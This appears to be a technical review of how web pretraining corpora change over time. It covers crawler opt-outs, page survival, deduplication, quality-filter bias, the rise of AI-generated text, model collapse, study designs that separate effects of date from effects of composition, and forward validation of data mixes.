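AnswerIndex originally reported 26.1% for the top 10,000, but corrected the figure after realising that it had counted sites that refused to show their robots.txt as blocking every crawler. Other errors make the count too low. Some sites allow CCBot in robots.txt but block it by other means, a practice that *Web crawl refusals* examines. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers in its own network, and these blocks do not appear in robots.txt.

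Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, also rarely enter its lists, so the lists undercount opt-outs. Lawenda found that 2.9% of the Slovak sites in the lists opted out of AI training, against 4.8% of the sites missing from them. The difference came from sites that block CCBot. An estimate based on Common Crawl would miss about a third of opt-outs.

Sites that block crawlers differ from those that allow them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated "high" for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, but only 4% of those rated "low" did. The share of FineWeb's tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. Blocking probably contributed, but the comparison starts three years before blocking became common, so other changes in the crawl may explain part of the fall. The researchers also estimated that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected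 before 2024 came from domains that now block CCBot from those same pages. The old snapshots still contain this text, so a developer who replaces them with new ones loses it, even if every page is still online and up to date.

### Which old pages survive

Pages also disappear without anyone blocking a crawler. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that about 27% of addresses on German university websites turn over each year. At that rate, 21% of the addresses would remain after five years and 4% after ten. The rate may differ for commercial sites.

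Web pages survive longer when somebody maintains the site, so the pages left from an earlier year are not a random sample of that year's web. Suppose that half of the pages in 2013 are carefully written and 90% of them survive each year, while the other half are careless and only 60% survive. After five years, 59% of the careful pages and 8% of the careless ones remain. The share of careful pages has risen from 50% to 88% only because careless pages disappeared faster.

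"Text from 2013" can mean text crawled in 2013 or text written in 2013 and crawled later. If careless pages disappear sooner than careful ones, a 2013 snapshot contains both kinds, but the 2013 pages that a crawler finds in 2018 are mostly the careful ones. The 2018 crawl then makes the old web look better than it was, and its recent text looks worse by comparison because the careless pages have not had time to vanish. In the FineWeb experiment with the 2013 snapshot, text that reappeared in later crawls trained a better model than text that did not, which suggests that real pages behave somewhat like this.

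### Duplicates and filters

The rule for removing duplicates can by itself create a difference between years. Suppose a crawler visits the same 100 pages every year from 2018 to 2022, plus 100 new, short-lived pages each year. A developer can remove duplicates only within each year's snapshot, or across all years while keeping either the first or the last copy.

| Rule | Pages dated 2018 | Pages dated 2019, 2020 and 2021 (each) | Pages dated 2022 |
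|---|---|---|---|
| Within each snapshot | 200, half of them lasting | 200, half of them lasting | 200, half of them lasting |
| Keep the first copy | 200, half of them lasting | 100, none lasting | 100, none lasting |
| Keep the last copy | 100, none lasting | 100, none lasting | 200, half of them lasting |

The crawled pages are identical in all three rows. If pages that stay online longer make better training text, keeping the first copy of each page makes the oldest year look best, and keeping the last copy makes the newest year look best. The choice also affects which facts stay in the corpus. If a company updates only the name of its chief executive on a page, the new version is a near-duplicate of the old one, so a program that keeps the first copy keeps the outdated name.

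Quality filters can also favour text from a particular period, because they learn what good text looks like from examples. Longpre and colleagues scored their four versions of C4 with a classifier that Google used for its PaLM and GLaM models. Newer versions scored lower on quality, but they were also slightly less toxic and contained more characters outside the basic English set, such as emojis and accented letters.

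The classifier had learned to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It also gave low scores to biomedical papers, academic papers and code. A falling score therefore means that newer web text looks less like the preferred sources, not necessarily that it is worse. Filtering with this classifier did improve models on most question-answering tasks, so the score is of some use, but the gains were largest in the academic and biomedical fields, whose texts it rated poorly.

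Three studies found different trends in quality scores for newer text, but their results are compatible because they scored different text and defined quality differently. Longpre and colleagues found falling scores in C4, which they scored before any quality classifier had removed part of it. Thomas and colleagues found flat scores, but they scored only text that had passed a quality classifier. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored random samples of FineWeb from each release since 2015 and found that the share of tokens good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Newer pages could easily look less like an encyclopedia and more like teaching material.

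The rise also means that a fixed threshold keeps about a sixth more of the newer text. One possible reason is that language models write fluent explanations that the educational classifier scores highly, though nobody has tested this on FineWeb. Scores also vary with a site's language. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) reports that DCLM's classifier gives higher scores to non-English hosts and Nemotron's to English ones. If the mix of languages in the crawl shifts, the two classifiers' scores will move in opposite directions.

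### Machine-written text

The largest recent change in web text is the spread of writing by language models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that almost no pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text before 2022 and about 24% did in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year afterward.

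| Pages in the August 2026 snapshot | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Most central domains in the link network | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |

These figures count pages, not words, so a page that a person polished with a model counts in full. They also describe unfiltered Common Crawl. Thomas and colleagues ran another detector on two filtered corpora, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, and found the same timing. Its average score was flat until ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and then rose sharply. So did the frequency of phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry". The drift in length, topics and embeddings had begun long before then, so machine-written text can't have started it, though it may have sped it up.

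How far one can trust the 24% depends on the detectors. Visokay and colleagues used two. The first is a classifier trained on labeled examples of human and machine writing. The second, which they ran only on pages with English text, has no such training and compares how predictable the text is to two language models. Both miss some machine text and flag some human text. If F is the share of human pages that a detector wrongly flags and S is the share of machine pages that it catches, then

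true share = (flagged share − F) / (S − F)

To measure F, the team ran the detectors on snapshots from before 2022, when nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They had set the first detector to wrongly flag 1% of the human writing in test collections, but on real web pages it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. Site templates seemed to trigger it. A commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that the first detector had flagged. This supports treating the first detector's flags as errors.

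S is harder to measure, because it requires examples of machine text that resemble what people publish. The first detector caught 72.5% of fully machine-written English text in collections it had not trained on. If it flags 20% of English-only pages, the formula gives a true share of (20 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or 23%. Had the detector caught 90%, the same flag rate would give 18%. In other languages it caught 36%, in tests that used models from 2023 and left out French, Spanish and Japanese. The estimate for English is therefore fairly reliable, but the one for other languages could be far off. Visokay and colleagues' full model combines both detectors and lets their error rates vary by page type, but it still depends on the same test collections.

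### Does machine-written text make later models worse?

If the web fills with the output of models trained on it, errors could feed back into later models. Shumailov and colleagues popularised this argument in 2024 as "model collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages they described. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases, such as unusual words or minority opinions. In late collapse, its output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

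The argument is strongest when each model trains only on the previous model's output. A very simple "model" illustrates why. It estimates an average from *n* measurements, then produces *n* artificial ones scattered around its estimate. The next model can train on these alone or on these plus all the earlier data. The table shows the expected squared error, with the first model's error set to 1.

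| Generation | Machine data replaces the old data | Machine data joins the old data | The same growing amount of real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

With replacement, every generation adds an error of the same size that is never corrected. With accumulation, the newest data is only 1/t of the total in generation *t*, so it adds 1/t² to the squared error, and the sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Accumulation is the main reply to the collapse argument. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly proves, in a more general case, that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data fully replaces real data, but that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

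Part of the remaining dispute is over what "collapse" means. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), some papers use the word only when performance keeps getting worse until the model is useless, which doesn't happen in the second column of figures. That paper calls it collapse when a model does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. The second column meets that definition, because 100 times as much data should have cut the error to 0.01, but the error rose. *Context Collapse* also cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Both results can be true, since a little real data can keep a model from becoming useless even when a little synthetic data limits how much it improves.

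Most of these models ignore the new text that people keep adding to the web. *ForTIFAI* (2025) argues that new human text is the main reason to train a new model at all. Its test therefore combines real and synthetic data over six stages, while the real share falls from 100% to about 15%. Website owners also choose and edit what they publish, which removes some errors before a crawler collects the text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026) reports wide support for accumulating real data as a remedy, but also a proof that the share of real data has to stay high enough. Researchers broadly agree about what happens when synthetic data fully replaces real data. They have not settled how much a mixture like today's web harms a large model, or what share of synthetic data would cause noticeable harm.

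The danger is probably greatest for languages with little text online. *Position* (2026) points out that generated content can more easily overwhelm a small body of real writing, and that these languages are already among the rare cases that model collapse erases first. Their share of machine-written pages may still be lower than English's, but detectors work worst in these languages, so a developer would find it hard to notice a rise in that share or filter the pages out.

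Apart from the facts they contain, old snapshots are worth keeping because text that Common Crawl collected before 2022 was almost certainly written by people, not machines. A corpus built only from the last five years of snapshots will lose its last pre-ChatGPT snapshots at the end of 2027. After that, its only writing from before ChatGPT will come from old pages that are still online and open to the crawler.

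## How can an effect of date be separated from an effect of what was collected?

Comparing a model trained on an older corpus with one trained on a newer corpus mixes the effect of date with the effect of what was collected. Adding more training years and test years to the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Why the matrix of dates is not enough

Suppose the loss of a model trained on year *s* and tested on year *t* is the sum of three terms:

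L(s, t) = a(s) + b(t) + g(t − s)

Here a(s) is how poor the text of year *s* is as training material for any test, b(t) is how hard the text of year *t* is for any model, and g is the cost of the temporal gap. The gap is just the test year minus the training year, so these terms can trade places. Take any number *c* and change all three:

- add c·s to a(s)
- subtract c·t from b(t)
- add c·(t − s) to g(t − s)

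The changes cancel, because c·s − c·t + c·(t − s) = 0. Every cell of the matrix stays the same, so no amount of data can show which version is right.

Here are two accounts of the same invented matrix. In one, each year of gap costs 0.02 in either direction, and each later year of training text is better by 0.005 on every test. In the other, all years of training text are equally good, but each year of gap costs 0.025 when the test data is newer and 0.015 when it is older, and each later test year is easier by 0.005. If a model trained and tested on 2018 text has a loss of 3.000, both accounts give these losses:

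| | Tested on 2018 text | Tested on 2021 text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2018 text | 3.000 | 3.060 |
| Trained on 2021 text | 3.045 | 2.985 |

The excess loss over the three-year gap is 0.075 forward (3.060 − 2.985) and 0.045 backward (3.045 − 3.000). In the second account, the forward figure is larger because predicting the future is harder than predicting the past. In the first, the gap adds 0.06 in both directions, and the better training text of 2021 raises the forward figure by 0.015 and lowers the backward figure by the same amount. Excess loss corrects for the difficulty of the test year but not for the quality of the training text. The asymmetry that Thomas and colleagues found in web text could therefore come from the direction of prediction, from better text in later crawls, or from both.

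The average of the forward and backward penalties is 0.06 in both accounts, so the penalty for distance in time is measurable even if its direction is not. Only a straight-line trend can move between the terms, so sudden changes are also visible in the matrix. If the crawler's new rules in 2017 had abruptly improved the text, for example, the matrix would show an abrupt improvement in models trained on later years.

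Demographers have the same problem with age, birth year and current year, since any two of them determine the third. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) explains that if the three effects simply add up, neither a different statistical set-up nor regrouping the years can solve the problem. Similarly, in machine learning, *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual measures of decline over time can't distinguish a model's failure to adapt from later data being harder for every model.

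Tests of forecasting on past events have a similar weakness. To detect lookahead bias, also called leakage, researchers usually compare a model's scores on older and newer questions and suspect leakage if the older ones score higher. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check to five large models, using only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have read the answers, but four of the five still scored higher on the older questions, because models know more about the period close to their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from leakage, even with unlimited questions, and conclude that separating them requires information from outside the test.

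### Designs that hold something fixed

Studies of training data usually get that information by holding something fixed. Each design in the table rules out one rival explanation and depends on its own assumption.

| Step | What it rules out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the same sources at every date | Sources that joined or left the corpus | Each source still publishes the same kind of material |
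| 2. Give every model the same number of tokens | Differences in amount | A token brings as much new content in one corpus as in the other |
| 3. Resample the old data to the new mix of sources | Differences in each source's share | Within a source, old and new documents differ only because of their date |
| 4. Train on two versions of the same documents | Differences in which documents got in | Edits reflect the passage of time and not a general improvement |
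| 5. Test on questions whose answers don't change | Test years of unequal difficulty | The subjects and wording favour no period |
| 6. Swap the text in one phase of training | Differences in all the other phases | The other phases contain no text from the later period |
| 7. Repeat every run with several random seeds | Chance | The seeds vary everything that chance can affect |

A source's contents can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared the same GitHub repositories in October 2024 and October 2025. The main repository of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628. Its share of the documents that supported answers to the test questions fell from 50.9% to 24.8%, while three other repositories together gained 15 percentage points. Someone studying only the main repository could mistake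 this reorganisation for ageing.

The collection date matters even when the sources and production dates are the same. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that detect malicious Android apps. They used the same rules to sample apps dated 2014 to 2018 from one archive as it stood in 2019 and as it stood in 2025. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014. Old malware keeps reappearing, so the archive's record of a past year changes. For web text, one precaution is to keep the delay between production and collection constant, for example by comparing text from 2018 collected in 2019 with text from 2023 collected in 2024. Otherwise, careless pages have had more time to disappear from the older text.

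Chow and colleagues also showed that the source of the apps can strongly affect a classifier's score. Their most accurate classifier overall had an F1 score of 0.81 when trained and tested on apps from Google Play, but only 0.26 when tested on apps from other markets instead. When the harmless apps and the malware came from different markets, the score rose to 0.94. It fell to 0.08 on a test set with the markets swapped, because the classifier had learned to recognise the market instead of the malware. None of these tests involved a gap in time, but if the mix of markets had changed from year to year, the same mistake would have looked like a model becoming outdated.

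Equal token budgets are easy to arrange, as Lazaridou and colleagues did, but they don't ensure equal amounts of distinct text. If one snapshot repeats many pages, a model may learn less from 8 billion of its tokens than from 8 billion tokens of another snapshot. It helps to apply the same deduplication rule to the snapshots from both dates and report how much text remains.

Questions with permanent answers can help separate the two accounts when the matrix alone cannot. A test made of them has no date, so it has no gap and is equally difficult for every model. The scores then depend only on the quality of the training year. In the invented example, the 2021 model would beat the 2018 model by 0.015 on a timeless test under the first account and would match it under the second. This works only if better training text helps as much on timeless questions as on dated text. The web also covers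 some timeless subjects more thoroughly in some years than in others, as the tests of yearly models on meteorites and forces showed.

Keeping the labels fixed can also fail to isolate an effect of date in less obvious ways. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly gene activity responds to an intervention. They used the same labels for every comparison, so changes in the labels could not explain changes in the scores. A simple linear model's rank correlation with the labels was 0.44 within one cell line on the same day and 0.40 across two cell lines, but 0.01 when it trained on measurements from day 2 and was tested on day 7. However, each label was the change in activity between day 2 and day 7. High activity on day 2 tends to go with a small rise and high activity on day 7 with a large one,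 so the relation between inputs and labels could reverse without any real drift. The same pattern appeared with labels recalculated from outside data, which makes this less likely to explain the whole drop.

Swapping one phase of training works well when everything before it is identical, as in the experiment that finished one chronological checkpoint on two different years of text. The two texts can still differ in how they were selected as well as in date. Giving an existing model a final phase of old text to make it behave like an old model has a further problem, because the model has already seen later text in pretraining. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) points this out and instead pretrains each model from scratch under a strict date limit.

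### Old documents in a new mix

Resampling is the most direct way to estimate how much of a difference in scores comes from the date of the data and how much from what was collected. Suppose a model trained on an old corpus scores 60.0 on a test, and one trained on a new corpus of the same size scores 65.0. The old corpus is half forum posts and half reference pages, and the new one is a quarter forum posts and three quarters reference pages. A developer builds two more corpora, one of old documents in the new proportions and one of new documents in the old proportions, and trains a model on each.

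| | Old mix of sources | New mix of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Old documents | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| New documents | 62.5 | 65.0 |

The mix and the date can validly be changed in either order, but the order affects how much of the 5-point gain each explains. Changing the mix first raises the score from 60.0 to 63.5, so the mix explains 3.5 points and the date 1.5. Changing the date first raises it to 62.5, so each explains 2.5 points.

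The two orders disagree because the date doesn't affect every source equally. Suppose the score is a weighted average of a value for each kind of page. Forum posts have a value of 53 in the old corpus and 57.5 in the new one, and reference pages have values of 67 and 67.5. These values reproduce all four scores. Forum posts gain 4.5 points from being newer and reference pages gain only 0.5, so the date matters more in a corpus with many forum posts. Real scores don't average this neatly, but source and date can interact in the same way.

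It is safest to report all four scores and both ranges, which are 2.5 to 3.5 points for the mix and 1.5 to 2.5 for the date. If a summary has room for only one figure each, it can give the averages, 3.0 and 2.0, and note that averaging is a convention. The order to use often depends on the decision being made. A developer who has already adopted the new mix and is deciding whether to replace old documents with new ones should use 1.5, the gain from newer documents in that mix.

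These figures can vary by chance from one training run to another. Suppose the scores of identical runs with different seeds have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of about 0.7. As a rule of thumb, which Zhang and Stadie also use, an experiment can reliably detect an effect of at least about 2.8 standard errors. One run per corpus could detect the 2.5-point effect of the mix, but detecting the 1.5-point effect of the date would take two. The disagreement between the orders is 1 point and depends on all four scores, so detecting it would take eight runs per corpus, or 32 in total. Few teams can afford that at full scale, which is a reason to run the comparison on small models first.

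To measure the recency effect, the developer should use categories that match sites and filters but not subjects. If the same news site wrote more about a pandemic in 2020 than in 2018, that difference is part of the effect of date, and matching subjects would remove it. But any change in selection that the categories miss will be counted as an effect of date. For example, a "forums" category could hide a shift from expert forums to casual ones.

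Resampling also discards data. If a source makes up 1% of the old corpus and 10% of the new one, matching the new mix without repeating documents means discarding at least nine tenths of the old corpus. The developer must then cut the other three corpora to the same size, or the comparison will confuse the effect of date with the effect of corpus size.

### Two versions of one document

Training on pairs of versions avoids most of these choices, because the documents are the same in both corpora. Zhang and Stadie used this method to measure leakage by continuing to train two copies of Qwen3.5-35B on the same 95 million tokens, which included invented news-style documents about real forecasting questions. One copy was trained on versions that stated the outcomes and the other on versions with the outcomes removed, so both gained the same background knowledge of the period.

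The researchers randomly assigned how many documents each question received, so easier questions could have received more only by chance. They measured the effect with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). The two copies did equally well on questions with no documents. The advantage of the copy that had read the outcomes grew with each increase in the number of documents and reached 0.063 at 64 documents.

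The experiment also tested a method that needs no twin. A model's general knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from its cutoff, but its memory of outcomes should end abruptly there, so any jump in performance at the cutoff would be leakage. Around the chosen date, the copy trained on the outcomes showed a jump of 0.052 and the other copy a jump of 0.012, but the average true effect per question was only about 0.024. Most of the outcomes in the documents were "no", so the model had also learned to lean towards "no", which hurt its forecasts of later events and made the jump bigger. A sharp jump can therefore be evidence that something changed at a date, even if the size of the jump is not a correct measure of the effect.

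Similar logic could help with changes in crawling, because the web changes gradually while a crawler's rules can change from one snapshot to the next. If text improves suddenly between two neighbouring snapshots, a change in the crawler is a more likely cause than the difference in date. The jump would measure the effect of the new rules only if nothing else changed at the same time.

A researcher could train one model on a set of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2019 and another on the same articles as they stood in 2024. The two training sets then cover the same subjects and come from the same site, and they contain the same amount of text if the researcher trims each pair of versions to equal length. But editors also correct mistakes and add sources, so the newer versions may be better for reasons that have little to do with changes in the world. The design also leaves out articles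 that didn't exist in 2019, so it measures only part of how a corpus changes.

### When the date was mostly composition

Software developers often fix security holes without announcing them, so tools that recognise these fixes are useful. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether a commit fixes a vulnerability. Their main dataset combined earlier collections into 88,687 commits from 1,341 C and C++ projects. Three quarters of the commits came from just 35 projects. The table shows the F1 scores of CodeBERT, a small pretrained code model, under three ways of splitting the data.

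| Split between training and test data | Code changes with the commit message | Code changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Whole projects held back | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| By date | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Scores were lowest on the split by date, which suggests that fixes change quickly over time. To check this, the team sorted the commits by date, moved a fixed-size window along them, and trained a new model on the code changes in each window. Each model trained on the same amount of data and was tested on the period just after its window. F1 still fell from 0.62 to 0.29 as the window moved.

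The commits in the window differed in more than their dates. The earlier collections had drawn on different projects in different periods, so the training and test projects overlapped less as the window moved. The share of fixes among the test commits also fell, because fewer of the later commits were linked to a published security advisory. Loose and colleagues conclude that the results mainly reflected the composition of the dataset, not a genuine change over time.

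The falling share of fixes could by itself account for much of the drop in F1. As an invented example, if a model catches 60% of fixes and wrongly flags 20% of other commits in every period, its F1 is 0.63 when 40% of commits are fixes and 0.35 when 10% are, although its ability to tell them apart hasn't changed. A comparison across periods therefore needs either a constant share of positive cases or a measure that doesn't depend on it. One such measure is the share of fixes a model misses when it may wrongly flag only 0.5% of other commits. Given only code changes, CodeBERT missed 85% under the random split and 99% under both the split by date and the split that held back projects. The split by date therefore looked no worse than holding back projects, but at 99% neither result could get much worse.

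The evidence for the conclusion is good but indirect. The trends in the projects and the share of fixes moved with the scores, but the team did not resample the data to hold them fixed. The team also ran the split by date only once, but ran the other splits three times. The study shows that the fall from 0.62 to 0.29 can't be read as ageing, but it doesn't rule out some ageing. Loose and colleagues say that measuring ageing would need a dataset whose composition stays stable over time, which current collections don't offer.

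A single date boundary can mislead even when the dataset is well balanced. Chow and colleagues trained malware classifiers on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the year after, so the gap was always the same. On one dataset, the classifier MalScan scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83 on a summary of F1 over the test year. It lost to both Drebin and HCC in the first three tests and beat both in the last. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average and the spread over several boundaries. Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't remove this luck, because every run uses the same boundary.

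### When a date changed the ranking

Sometimes the way researchers choose a comparison group introduces a difference in date. To test methods for detecting whether a model trained on a given piece of code, researchers need code that the model certainly trained on and code that it certainly didn't. The easiest way to be certain of the second group is to use code written after the model's release, which also makes that group newer than the first.

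In *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects the results, and they extended the experiment with code from 2026. They compared the same 600 functions from known training data with 600 functions from each of three later periods. The table shows the AUC averaged over eight code models, where 0.5 means guessing.

| Source of the comparison code | Perplexity | Min-30%++ | ReCaLL |
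|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, from 2024 onwards | 0.578 | 0.585 | 0.786 |
| Late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.666 | 0.679 |
| January to July 2026 | 0.738 | 0.756 | 0.730 |

The perplexity method assumes that code is more predictable to a model that was trained on it. Min-30%++ makes the same assumption but uses only the 30% of tokens with the lowest probability scores after adjustment. ReCaLL measures how much the model's predictions change when code from outside the training data is placed before the code being tested. ReCaLL did far better than Min-30%++ with the original comparison code, but Min-30%++ did better when the comparison code was from 2026.

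The models and the training code were the same in every row, so the rise in the first two columns can't mean that the methods got better at detecting memory. Newer code uses libraries and names that the models have never seen, so it is less predictable and easier to tell from old code. To that extent, the methods detect the age of the code. ReCaLL's early lead probably had a similar cause. The code that ReCaLL puts before each sample came from the same recent collection as the comparison code. Li and colleagues found that these two sets of code shared sequences of more than three tokens, while the training code shared none with the code that ReCaLL adds. Zhang and Stadie cite a 2024 study of ordinary text which found that detection at the scale of pretraining is close to guessing, and that earlier successes came from a difference in dates.

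Li and colleagues recommend that researchers report when both groups of code were collected and compare methods over the same periods. A stronger remedy is to choose at random which documents enter the training data, as the OLMo 2 experiment did with its matched pairs. The two groups then have the same dates on average, and any difference between them comes from training. This requires control over the training run, so researchers can't use it to investigate a commercial model.

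### What no design can separate

Resampling needs old and new documents from the same source, so it can't separate the two effects when a source exists in only one period. For example, there is no PyTorch documentation from 2013, so the benefit a newer corpus gets from its PyTorch pages can't be divided into an effect of their date and an effect of their inclusion. The same problem arises with sites that have closed or now block the crawler, which appear only in older crawls.

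A partial answer is still possible if sources that exist in both periods supply, say, 80% of the new corpus. For that part, the developer can estimate how much of the difference comes from date and how much from the mix of sources, then report the effect of adding the other 20% separately. Applying the first result to the whole corpus would assume, without any measurement to support it, that new sources behave like old ones.

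Machine-written text is a harder case because it is characteristic of a recent period but also appears in long-established sources. A developer can filter it from the 2026 corpus and apply the same filter to the 2018 corpus, where it will remove almost nothing except human-written pages flagged by mistake. The comparison then shows the effect of date among pages that pass the filter. But the web of 2018 had no chatbot text, so someone would have to generate a corpus with 2018 facts and a 2026 share of machine-written pages. The spread of this text is an effect of selection if the developer could have left it out, and an effect of date otherwise, but detectors are too unreliable to settle that for every page.

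Some data have no usable dates. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a single snapshot can't show drift however one divides it, and advises making coverage of time the first criterion for choosing a dataset. Web corpora have part of this problem. An experiment can compare the 2018 crawl with the 2024 crawl, but it can't separate the effect of when pages were written from the effect of when they were crawled unless someone recovers the writing dates from the pages.

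## How can one tell beforehand whether newer data will help?

A developer can pick a past date, train models only on data available by then, and see which mix of old and new data works best on the data that came later. Repeating this test at several past dates is called forward validation, or backtesting in finance. The test can compare any of the policies described earlier, such as using a five-year window, using the whole history, or giving data less weight as it ages.

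1. Keep the timestamps. Without dates, only a random split is possible, and it puts close neighbours of the test examples into the training data.
2. Hold out the latest period. This stops the developer from choosing a mix that is good at filling gaps in the past and bad at what comes afterwards.
3. Train each candidate on earlier data only, with the same number of tokens and the same settings. Otherwise a mix may win because it is larger or because it contains the answers.
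4. Compare all the candidates on the held-out period. A hard period then lowers every score, so it can't be mistaken for a bad mix.
5. Repeat at several past cutoffs, because one period may be unusual.

Here is an invented comparison between a five-year window and the whole history. A negative number means that the window had the lower loss.

| Training data up to the end of | Tested on | Window's loss minus whole history's loss |
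|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | −0.010 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −0.014 |
| 2023 | 2024 | +0.006 |
| 2024 | 2025 | −0.012 |

The window does better than the whole history in three of the four tests and by 0.0075 on average, but a developer who had run only the 2024 test would have chosen the whole history. After choosing a policy from all four tests, the developer applies it to all the data up to today, including the periods used for testing. The comparison takes eight training runs, so developers of a large model have to run it on smaller models in its place.

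The test period should also match the period of use. If a model comes out six months after its data cutoff and people use it for a year, the most relevant test data come from months 7 to 18 after each past cutoff. In *Incremental Evaluation and Training in Relational Deep Learning*, Peleška and Šír (2026) ran repeated forward tests on 12 prediction tasks from four databases and gave less weight to test periods further from the cutoff. If each period counts half as much as the one before, three equally large periods get weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. This weighting suits a team that retrains often, but a team that will use the same model for two years should weight both years equally. For some of the study's tasks, the data covered too short a time for more than two rounds of training.

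Forward validation shows which corpus to use, but not whether that corpus did better because of its date or because of how it was crawled and filtered. The reason may not matter for choosing a corpus, but it does matter for predicting whether next year's crawl will bring the same gain.

### What a random split hides

Network operators have to infer from the outward form of encrypted data whether a connection carries video, a game or a file download. In *SEROA*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained classifiers on about eleven months of such traffic, sorted into five kinds of service. With a random split, all three scored over 90% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. When the classifiers were trained on traffic from before 6 May 2021 and tested on traffic from that day onwards, they scored about 75%. When only the final layer was trained on the labeled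 traffic, they scored between 20% and 50%.

The team kept only applications with enough traffic both before and after the date, so the fall doesn't come from applications missing from the training data. Some of the fields the classifiers read are random for each connection, and others depend on the route the data took, so a pattern learned from them may not last. The result comes from a single boundary date, and the gap could be larger or smaller at another.

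### Do recent scores predict the next ones?

Forward validation assumes that results on the latest period help predict results on the next. Thomas and colleagues tested this on their twelve dated benchmarks with 13 open models, six of which they also ran in a reasoning mode, for 19 setups in all. They scored each model on every year or month of data, then predicted its next score from the earlier ones. The table shows the average prediction error in percentage points.

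| Prediction of the next score | Yearly scores | Monthly scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight line through past scores | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Average that favours recent scores (exponential smoothing) | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The first row shows the usual practice of pooling all the test data. Using only the latest year cut the error by about a third. The latest monthly score was less reliable than a smoothed average of monthly scores, probably because a single month has fewer examples and more chance error. Choosing a training window involves the same trade-off between recency and sample size.

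Model rankings based on old scores can also be out of date. On sorting arXiv papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average over all past years for each of the 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode was the best model in 10 of them. With yearly scores, the methods that took account of time roughly halved the number of bad choices, defined as models that scored more than two points below the best one.

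A more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better choice of model. With monthly data, the latest score predicted the next one better than the historical average did, but it was worse for picking the best model. If next month's questions are harder for all models, a forecast can miss by several points without affecting the ranking. When Thomas and colleagues removed the part of the error that all models shared, the latest score's advantage over the historical average shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. Forecasts from Chronos-2 kept a 23.3% advantage and also led to better model choices.

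The models may have memorised some of the data in these benchmarks, since much of it is older than they are. Thomas and colleagues therefore repeated the monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, using only months after each model's training cutoff. Using the latest score still gave a 39% lower error than using the historical average.

They then applied the idea to training data, using their earlier comparison of a five-year window with the whole history of FineWeb. Picking whichever did better in the most recent yearly evaluation gave the better model for the following year in 97% of cases across FineWeb, PubMed and arXiv. The arXiv result is the most useful because neither policy was generally better there, so a fixed rule would often have been wrong.

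With five-year-old evaluations, the choice was right in only 51% of cases on FineWeb, about the same as chance. This is probably because text from five years earlier lies at the edge of the recent window or outside it, so testing on it favours the model trained on the whole history. On PubMed and arXiv, old evaluations worked about as well as new ones. These results come from choosing between two candidates, using models with 411 million parameters. A developer comparing twenty similar mixes would probably pick the best one much less often.

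### When the answers leak into training

Leakage means that information from the test period reached the model during training. The model may have seen the test material itself, or its training data may include text from after the supposed cutoff that reveals the answers. Either way, the model can recall what it is supposed to predict, so the backtest overstates how well it will perform on new data. In a comparison of training mixes, leakage tends to favour the newest mix, which is the most likely to contain such text.

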